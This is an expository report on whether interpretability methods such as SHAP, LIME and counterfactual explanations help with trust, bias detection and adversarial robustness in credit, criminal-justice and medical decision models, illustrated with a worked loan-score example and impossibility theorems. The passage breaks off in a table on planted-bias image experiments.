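# Does interpretability help trust, bias detection and adversarial robustness in decision-support models?

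## The three claims, and the models they are made about

A decision-support model turns data about a case into a score or prediction that a person or institution acts on. Lenders use these models to judge loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Courts use them to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again, and card companies use them to flag payments that look fraudulent. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs.

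Researchers recommend interpretability for these models on three grounds: it reveals hidden biases, gives users good reason to trust a prediction, and makes the model harder to fool. These claims often appear together. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine learning in healthcare, lists trust, robustness and fairness among the reasons for wanting interpretable clinical models. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, name bias detection and the exposure of possible attacks one after the other. But the claims concern different people. An auditor or developer looks for bias, a loan officer or doctor decides whether to trust a prediction, and an attacker tries to fool the model. Evidence for one claim may therefore have little bearing on the others.

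### Models that people can read and models they cannot

Developers usually build a decision-support model by running an algorithm on records of past cases with known outcomes, such as loans and whether the borrower repaid. The algorithm searches for a formula that links the record to the outcome. The formula can be short. Fair Isaac, the company behind the American FICO credit score, fits its credit models by logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company cites interpretability as a reason for choosing this method.

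Other models are black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for models too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for models whose owners keep them secret. The formula behind COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but the tool's documentation suggests that a person could read the formula if the owner published it. Publishing a deep neural network would do much less to help people understand it, because it may contain millions of interacting quantities.

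Simple types of model also become unreadable as they grow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can make sense of a prediction when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if the user can see every weight. Lipton proposes a strict test of whether a person could take the inputs and the formula and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can fail that test while a compact neural network passes it.

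A model is interpretable by design if it is simple enough for a person to read directly: a short scorecard, a small tree, or an additive model in which each input contributes separately to the total. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The literature blurs this distinction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, so even specialists struggle to follow.

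### A loan score with three inputs

An invented loan score is small enough to check every definition by hand:

s = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × years employed − 0.4 × district

The bank approves the loan when s is at least 0. It standardises income and years employed, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. District is either 0 or 1, and 30% of applicants live in district 1. One applicant has income 0.4, years employed 0.2 and an address in district 1. The score is 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.40 = −0.14, so the bank refuses the loan, although the applicant earns more and has worked longer than average.

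This score is interpretable by design, and anyone who reads the formula can see how much living in district 1 lowers it. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.8, so a resident of district 1 needs an income 0.8 standard deviations higher than an otherwise identical resident of district 0 to get the same score. Ethnicity is not in the formula, but if members of an ethnic minority mostly live in district 1, district is a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about a protected trait. Readers cannot tell from the formula whether the penalty is unfair, since people in district 1 might really repay less often, or the bank's old records might reflect years of harsher treatment.

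A weight also depends on which other inputs the developers included. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, the district weight of −0.4 might shrink or vanish if the bank added applicants' savings as an input.

An outcome audit looks for bias by comparing a model's outputs or errors across groups, for instance the approval rates of two ethnic groups, or the share of good borrowers in each group whom the bank turns away. The auditor needs the outputs and the applicants' group membership, but not access to the inside of the model. So interpretability adds to such an audit only if it helps auditors find biases the audit misses, or trace where a known disparity comes from.

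### Explanations made after training

Developers use post hoc explanations for models that nobody can read. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one prediction. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The formula describes the model's behaviour around that one case and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

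*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the gap between an applicant's score and the average score. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how far each addition moves the expected score, and averages these changes over every possible order. For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, each input receives its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

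| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Years employed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.06 |
| District | −0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.28 |

The average score is −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12. Adding the three attributions to it gives the applicant's score, −0.14. The attribution to district is −0.28 instead of the full −0.40 because the average score already includes −0.12 of the penalty.

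A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, such as a chest X-ray. It highlights the regions where a small change would most affect the model's output. A radiologist can use it to see which regions the model is sensitive to, but not what the model computes from them.

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. With European data protection law in mind, they wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one without having to grasp the model's internal logic. For the applicant with the score of −0.14, either an income of 0.68 instead of 0.4 or an address in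 district 0 would have been enough. A letter that mentioned only income would be true, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that the address counted. The "smallest" change also depends on how one measures distance between applicants, and Wachter and colleagues think that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than one.

Any of these explanations can lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" might reproduce the model's predictions quite accurately while misdescribing the calculation.

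### Altered inputs, trust and reliance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes too small to see could alter a network's classification of an image. Adversarial robustness is how well a model's outputs withstand such alterations. The idea also applies to tabular data. An applicant who overstates income by 0.28 standard deviations turns the refusal into an approval.

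Gaming means changing one's recorded features to get a better decision without changing what the score is meant to measure. It doesn't require lying. If the applicant moves to a cousin's address in district 0 and registers there, the score rises from −0.14 to 0.26, but the applicant's ability to repay a loan stays the same. Lipton describes a real example, in which borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

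The everyday meaning of trust is too broad, so this report uses two terms. Trust here means a user's stated confidence in a model. Researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire; *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) collects 90 studies, 60 of which did so. Reliance is what users do with the model's advice, and it is appropriate when they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats appropriate reliance as the intended effect of interpretable models.

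Explanations can increase trust in a model without improving decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. A loan officer who follows all of them makes 80 correct decisions. If explanations lead the officer to reject 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 5 of the 80 right ones, the total rises to 85. If the officer rejects the same 10 wrong ones but 15 right ones, it falls to 75. The officer might report more or less trust in the model in either case, so telling the cases apart requires comparing decisions with outcomes.

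### The claims as chains of premises

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the clearest early statement of the bias claim. It starts from the premise that some goals cannot be fully specified. A bank can measure a credit model's accuracy, but nobody can list in advance everything that might make the model discriminatory. The paper offers interpretability as a fallback, because "if the system can explain its reasoning, we then can verify" whether the reasoning is sound. This argument holds only if four things are true.

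1. The model uses a bad reason, meaning that some input or combination of inputs moves its outputs in a way that its owner could not defend.
2. The explanation shows that reason.
3. Someone who reads the explanation notices that the reason is bad.
4. Someone with the power to change the model or overrule it does so.

A chain of steps like this is less likely to succeed than any single step in it. Suppose a model does use a bad reason, and each remaining step succeeds in eight cases out of ten where the previous one did. The explanation then leads to a correction about half the time. The first premise, that the model uses a bad reason, can also fail. If a lender's income records are less accurate for one group, the model will make more mistakes about that group, even though every weight in it may look reasonable.

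Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations help users decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it and whether to trust a model enough to deploy it, because users have knowledge that the model lacks. A doctor who sees that a diagnosis of flu rests on sneezing and headache can judge whether that makes sense for the patient. They also cite a data set in which the patient's identification number strongly predicted the diagnosis. This is a spurious signal, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real question. Standard accuracy tests would miss it because the test records contain the same pattern, but an explanation would list the number among the reasons for the prediction.

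1. Wrong predictions tend to rest on worse reasons than right ones.
2. The explanation reports the reasons faithfully.
3. The user knows enough to tell the good reasons from the bad.
4. The user follows or rejects the advice accordingly.

Lipton questioned what "trust" means. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, then demonstrating the model's accuracy should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing. Interpretability can help when the test data differ from the cases the model will be used on, or when a user needs to know which cases the model gets right as well as how many. But using explanations to judge individual predictions assumes that wrong predictions rest on worse reasons, which isn't always true. A loan score can weigh income and employment sensibly and still be wrong about a borrower who falls ill the following year, and no explanation of the score would warn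 the loan officer about the illness.

DARPA, the American military research agency, turned the trust claim into a research programme, which it formulated in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, it aimed for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and a typical user was an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue. Appropriate trust includes trusting a system less where it is weak. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation.

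The robustness claim has two versions, which need different evidence. The first is that understandable models are inherently more robust. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) calls robustness a "byproduct of interpretability". It argues that a model's mechanism differs from human cognition, so it is unsurprising that the model errs on altered inputs that would not mislead a person.

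1. Attackers exploit patterns that affect the model's output but mean nothing to people.
2. A model that works by reasons people understand contains fewer of these patterns.
3. Such a model therefore has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

The other version, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put forward, allows that the model may have as many weaknesses as any other.

1. An explanation shows which changes to the inputs could flip a prediction.
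2. Developers use it to find the weak points before attackers do.
3. They can repair those points without opening new ones.

The loan score is a difficult case for both versions. It is so easy to understand that anybody who has the formula can work out that 0.28 of extra income is enough. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces adversarial examples back to work from 2004 on spam filters that used linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) remarked that people had often blamed deep networks for a problem that linear classifiers share. In the second version, developers keep their head start only as long as attackers cannot obtain the same explanations.

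### Rudin's case for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that people need to understand high-stakes models but rejects post hoc explanation as a way to do so. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, a bank or court could use the explanation instead. Any real explanation therefore differs from the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

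People accept this because they believe that accuracy requires complexity. Rudin calls that belief a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as credit files and criminal records. Her main example is a list of rules that the CORELS algorithm produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS on those data.

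Complexity also causes problems. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-item questionnaire, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If the formula were published, they would see the omission at once and could adjust for it.

Rudin therefore argues that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that a company can hardly charge for a model that is just a short rule.

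Rudin's opponents on accuracy include Gunning and Aha, who ran the DARPA programme. They see an inherent tension between performance and explainability and illustrate it with a graph they call "notional". Rudin objects to an earlier version of that graph because no data lie behind it. Lipton worries that doctors may quickly accept a transparent model because they are comfortable with it, leaving patients worse off if it predicts less well. Since the trade-off probably varies from task to task, Rudin's milder proposal has a good deal to recommend it, as it would at least produce figures on accuracy.

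Rudin's argument about faithfulness seems stronger than the conclusion she draws from it. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that an explanation often cannot match the model completely, and ask only that it be accurate for cases close to the one being explained. An imperfect explanation might still expose a crude bias, much as an imperfect medical test can find a disease. Rudin also expects people to detect and debate bias more easily in an interpretable model. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about readers, who may not notice a bad reason even when a perfectly faithful formula shows it.

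### What each kind of evidence can test

Mathematical results are relevant to whether an explanation can ever reveal a model's bad reason for a decision, and to whether simple models must have fewer weaknesses. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet, but conditions at real lenders and hospitals may not meet those assumptions.

Researchers use laboratory tests to check whether explanations show a model's bad reasons in practice. They plant a bias or a spurious signal in a model, so that the right answer is known, and check whether the explanation shows it. To test robustness, they attack readable and unreadable models and count how many attacks succeed. A planted bias may be cruder than one that arises by accident, so missing it is stronger evidence against an explanation method than finding it is in the method's favor.

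Whether anyone notices, and whether users follow the right advice, are questions about people. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of test. In the first, experts do their real work. In the second, which is cheaper, lay people do a simplified task. The third involves no people and uses a formal proxy for a good explanation, such as the length of a rule list. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that nobody can vary interpretability directly. Experimenters instead vary something concrete, such as the number of inputs or whether participants see the weights, and measure what participants then do. The DARPA programme planned to compare users who received explanations with users who received partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Random assignment makes such comparisons convincing for the participants and task studied, but the results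 may not apply to real work, because a volunteer who judges invented loans for an hour has neither the caseload nor the responsibilities of a loan officer.

The last link of the bias chain is whether someone with power acts. Experiments can hardly test this, because it depends on budgets, lawyers and an institution's willingness to admit a mistake. It can be studied through cases from systems in use, which record who found a bias, by what method, and what the owner did next. However, these cases seldom show what would have happened without an explanation, and they exclude biases that nobody found.

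## Theory: what an explanation can prove about bias

An explanation can expose a biased model only if it shows what makes the model biased. Researchers have proved several results about when this can happen, mostly about feature attribution methods such as SHAP. The invented loan score is simple enough to illustrate the main ideas with calculations done by hand.

### The Shapley calculation

The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. To apply it to a model, one first needs v(S), the score one would expect for an applicant after learning only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

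φ(i) = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all M! orders in which one could learn them, and S contains the inputs that come before i in each order.

The loan score has three inputs, which can be revealed in six orders. With no inputs known, the expected score is the average, −0.12. Learning that income is 0.4 raises it to 0.08, adding the years employed raises it to 0.14, and adding that the address is in district 1 lowers it to −0.14. Starting with the address instead lowers the expected score to −0.40, then income raises it to −0.20 and years employed to −0.14. Each input moves the score by the same amount in every order, so averaging over the orders gives the familiar attributions of +0.20, +0.06 and −0.28. The order matters only when inputs interact in the model or when one input carries information about another, as a proxy does.

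### An input that the model does not use

Suppose that 60% of applicants belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 10% of group A and 60% of group B live in district 1. The district then accounts for 30% of all applicants, as before. If income and years employed are independent of both ethnicity and address, the average score is −0.04 in group A and −0.24 in group B. An outcome audit would find this gap of 0.20 immediately.

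An auditor who wants SHAP to show the gap might add ethnicity to the inputs to explain, although the model doesn't use it. The result depends on how SHAP fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. Marginal SHAP draws them from all applicants, regardless of the known inputs. Knowing the applicant's ethnicity then doesn't change the expected prediction, so ethnicity gets a SHAP value of 0.

The conditional version draws the unknown inputs from applicants who share the known ones. Learning that the applicant belongs to group B raises the chance of an address in district 1 from 30% to 60%, which lowers the expected score from −0.12 to −0.24. Ethnicity therefore gets −0.12 when it comes before district and 0 when it comes after, because the address is then already known. Each case covers half of the orders, so the average is −0.06. District gets −0.28 when it comes before ethnicity and −0.16 when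 it comes after, an average of −0.22.

| Input | Marginal, either group | Conditional, group B | Conditional, group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Years employed | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| District | −0.28 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Ethnicity | 0 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Score, including the baseline of −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The last column is for an applicant from group A with the same income, employment and address. The model treats the two applicants identically, but the conditional version explains their scores differently.

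Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, recommend the marginal version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for studying the process that produced the data. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with inputs that the model did use. They then simulated loan applicants who reset their highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the marginal version, because changing an input that the model does not use has no effect on the prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the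 two versions a source of controversy.

The marginal version also has a technical weakness. It keeps one person's known inputs and fills in the unknown ones with other people's values, which can produce a file with a very high income and a very low tax bill. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that this forces the model to extrapolate to cases for which it had little or no training data. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats unrealistic applicants.

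In an audit, the marginal version shows whether the formula uses ethnicity, and the conditional version shows whether ethnicity helps predict the score. Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional version to catch a model that depends on an excluded trait through its correlates, though they add that a plain correlation analysis could also find the proxy. The conditional version also understates the gap between groups in the loan example. It gives ethnicity −0.06 for everyone in group B and +0.04 for everyone in group A, a difference of 0.10, which is half the real gap. The rest goes to district because the method splits credit between correlated inputs.

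The marginal version can do better here if the auditor compares groups instead of reading one applicant's explanation. District's average attribution is −0.12 in group B and +0.08 in group A, and the difference of 0.20 accounts for the whole gap between the groups. The outcome audit alone finds the gap but not its source. Because SHAP values always add up to the score, an auditor can split the gap this way for any model, although the parts are harder to interpret when inputs interact.

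Neither version of SHAP can settle whether the treatment is unfair, and neither can the formula. The bank could have the same formula and the same mix of applicants whether people in district 1 really repay less often or its old records are skewed against them. Each version of SHAP would give the same results in both cases, because it uses only the model and the distribution of its inputs. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to investigate how the bank made its records. Even if residents of district 1 do repay less often, people could still disagree about whether a lender should count an address against someone.

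### The impossibility theorems

With a linear score, the auditor can at least recover the formula. The district's attribution of −0.28, divided by the 0.7 that separates the applicant from the average, gives back the weight of −0.4. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that users cannot count on this kind of inference when models are more flexible. Their result applies to every attribution method with two properties:

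- A method is complete if the attributions for a case add up to the difference between its score and the average score.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The word describes the method here; the model itself can be curved.

Both properties hold for the marginal version of SHAP and for integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline case to the actual one.

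The theorem concerns a user who sees the attributions for one case and must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near it. For example, the user might have to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Someone who ignores the model and picks the first hypothesis with probability q will be right with probability q when it is true and 1 − q when the second is true, so the two success rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a sum greater than 1. By this measure, the user has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

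The result holds under three conditions. The input must vary continuously around the case. The method's comparison population must include some cases outside the neighbourhood. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour the user cares about with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this last condition.

The proof combines the two properties. In a model that adds up a separate function of each input, they imply that an input's attribution equals its contribution to the applicant's score minus its average contribution across the population. That average depends on people whose inputs are very different from the applicant's. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from £0 to £100,000, and an applicant who earns £50,000 wants to know whether earning £10,000 more would help. In each of the following models, income contributes 0 to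 this applicant's score.

| Contribution of income to the score | Effect of earning £10,000 more | Average contribution | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every income | None | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 up to £40,000, climbing to +0.1 at £60,000, then level | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 up to £40,000, falling to −0.1 at £60,000, then level | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 up to £60,000, then climbing to 1 at £100,000 | None | 0.2 | −0.2 |

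An attribution of 0 is therefore compatible with a model that ignores income, one that rewards it and one that penalises it. In the last row, income has an attribution of −0.2 although a raise of £10,000 would make no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. They hold the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change the slope of a line outside that neighbourhood until the average produces whatever attribution they want. If the input were the percentage of minority residents in an applicant's postcode, an attribution of 0 would likewise not show that the model ignores it.

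### How far the theorems reach

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope cannot change far away without also changing nearby. The same is true of the loan score and any logistic regression of the kind Fair Isaac uses, at least before the final conversion into a probability.

The theorem also applies to flexible additive models, even though they count as interpretable by design. All four models in the table are additive. But anyone who has such a model can see which way its income curve slopes, so the theorem is no argument against the model itself. A user can also recover the curve's shape by plotting SHAP attributions from many applicants against income, since each attribution equals the height of the curve minus the same constant. The theorem rules out inferring the direction of the slope from one applicant's attribution, which is what a loan officer or a rejected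 applicant would usually have.

The formal statement covers only continuous inputs, but ethnicity, sex and district are often categories. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. The problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no input in an additive model. District's attribution for a resident of district 1 is then always 0.7 times its effect, so it is 0 only if the model ignores district. When inputs interact, the attribution can still mislead, because an equal bonus for the average applicant can cancel out a penalty for this applicant. The proof also leaves out the conditional version of SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result, though it would need a different argument.

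The theorem rules out guarantees by showing that misleading models exist in the family, but a bank's training procedure might rarely produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also proved that, for a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the local slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and found the true local behaviour by varying one input at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all of the tests. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images. These experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in trained models, though small networks on textbook datasets differ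 considerably from a lender's production model.

### Asking the model directly

To find out what a model would do with a slightly different input, one can change the input and run the model again. Changing the loan applicant's district from 1 to 0 raises the score from −0.14 to 0.26, so the address was decisive. A SHAP value averages many such runs over the population, so it may not show what this particular change would do.

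Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs a reliable answer takes. They assume a limit L on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The user wants to know whether moving an input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and tries n random values in that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

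Five runs are enough to detect the effect of a single input with 92% probability when L = 1, the movement is up to 5% and the effect is 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can quickly run a credit model that many times, but the auditor needs access to the model and a precise question.

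Direct queries can miss bias. They can show that the loan score depends on district, but not that district stands in for ethnicity, because ethnicity is not one of the model's inputs and so cannot be varied. Showing that link requires data on the ethnic makeup of each district.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the negative results beyond complete and linear methods. They assume the user already knows that the model belongs to some family. The prediction rules out some members of the family, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the remaining set's ability to fit random labels, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Counterfactual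 explanations are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

They conclude that a developer who offers such explanations should also disclose how simple or stable the model is, or give explanations that hold for a region around the case. That seems sensible, but their definition is demanding. If a bank truthfully reports that an address in district 0 would have led to approval, with everything else unchanged, this proves that the model uses the address, however complex the rest of the model is. The auditor has then learned the fact that mattered, even if the set of remaining models is as complex as before.

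### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one model, and the bank could often have trained another that predicts equally well. Suppose nearly everyone in district 1 also uses the same bank branch. A model that subtracts 0.4 for the district and one that subtracts 0.4 for the branch would give nearly every applicant the same score. Marginal SHAP would attribute −0.28 to district in the first model and 0 in the second.

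*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how common such disagreement is by comparing pairs of models that made the same yes-or-no predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model gives most weight to prior convictions and the linear model to age. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, since two models can give the same yes-or-no answer but different scores.

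SHAP can explain accurate models of the same data differently even when the inputs are independent. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent inputs and trained several accurate black-box models on them. SHAP gave different values for different models, and sometimes a different order of importance. Two of the inputs had almost the same true importance, 24 and 25 points, so a small fitting error would be enough to swap them.

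The swaps can be much larger when inputs are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same when the developer retrains it, and put every pair of inputs in order. If equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. In their example, the most important input may switch between income and the debt-to-income ratio when a lender retrains the same model with different random numbers. They found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

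Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxies are unreliable when inputs are correlated. This is right if the auditor wants to know something general, such as whether lending in this market depends on district. It is less convincing for an audit of the model the bank uses. If that model subtracts 0.4 for living in district 1, it treats residents of that district worse, and the bank can't defend this by pointing to another model that uses the branch instead. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable. But the average may describe none of those models, including the one that refused the applicant.

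Multiplicity also means an explanation that shows no sign of bias is weak evidence of fairness. District has an attribution of 0 in the model that uses the branch, so an auditor who checks only for district would approve it. But that model produces nearly the same gap between groups A and B.

### Whether a decision was wrong

A rejected applicant may care less about how the model behaves in general than about whether this refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined whether explanations can establish that. They call a decision correct if it follows from the lender's own threshold and the true probability of repayment for someone with the applicant's real input values, which the lender may have recorded wrongly. They combine explanations with common-sense rules, such as that nearly identical applicants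 should get the same decision. They prove that even if the rule is valid and the explanation contradicts it, this shows only that there is an error for this applicant or one with similar input values.

Their counterexample uses a single input x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the lender's rule is to approve anyone above 0.5, but the model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns from a counterfactual explanation that a value just above 0.25 would have been enough. The two cases are close, so the applicant reasonably suspects an error. The refusal was correct, however, and the error is in approving people just above 0.25.

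LIME has the same weakness. At x = 0.6 the model's output falls as x rises, although the true probability increases, and LIME accurately reproduces this wrong slope. Yet the model correctly approves the applicant at 0.6. Freiesleben and colleagues also found a case in a dataset of 1,000 German credit records where a decision tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. This is good evidence that the tree, which was only 68% accurate, is a poor model, but it doesn't show that this applicant would have repaid. They reach the same conclusion for anchors, which are rules that nearly guarantee a model's decision near a case. They discuss Shapley values only briefly, and doubt that even a variant built on counterfactuals would reliably detect errors near the applicant.

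Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence. An applicant can show that the bank's record is wrong. If the bank had entered district 1 by mistake, correcting the entry would raise the loan score to 0.26, and the bank should approve the loan by its own standards. Applicants can also submit relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see their recorded data and try alternative inputs. They argue that European data protection law, which the EU's highest court has applied to credit scoring, may already give people that right.

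Their third kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong, so a model drawn at random from this set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. That is a reason for a human to look at the case again, but it is far from proof that the refusal was a mistake.

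Multiplicity helps less against bias that all the models share. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside, and note that a decision that is correct in their sense can still be objectionable when the data reflect discrimination. If the bank's old records overstate defaults in district 1, all 100 models may learn the same penalty for that district and produce the same refusal.

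## Laboratory tests with biases planted in the model

The impossibility theorems leave open how often explanations fail on the models people really train. Laboratory tests with planted biases help to measure this.

### How to plant a bias

The experimenter picks a spurious signal, adds it to the training records of one class, and trains a model on the altered data. A bank could do this by adding a meaningless file code to the record of every past borrower who defaulted. The model will probably learn that the code predicts default. To check, the bank takes 200 applicants whom the model approves, adds the code to their files and runs the model again. If the model now refuses 180 of them, it relies on the code. For comparison, a second model trained on the original records should refuse almost none of them.

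Planting a bias in a model gives the experimenter a ground truth that field studies lack. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a lender's real model can't tell whether the model is unbiased or the explanation missed the bias.

Planting a bias makes the test less realistic. A planted signal is usually a single mark tied to one class, whereas a real proxy such as district may also carry legitimate information. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many tests with a known right answer avoid the correlations between relevant and irrelevant inputs found in real data. The design also leaves out biases that come from inaccurate records rather than from a bad reason for a decision.

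### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of this kind. The test used three image tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The planted signals were a hospital's tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. A model counted as biased if adding the signal to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class paired with that signal. In a clean model, each signal moved fewer than 10%.

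The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution took the form of saliency maps from four methods. Concept activation measures how sensitive the model's output is to a concept, such as the wrist, using example images that the user must supply. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the model's output for a given image.

For the saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two maps look on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the ranges across the four methods for the hand X-rays:

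| Comparison | Tag | Blur | A useful method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
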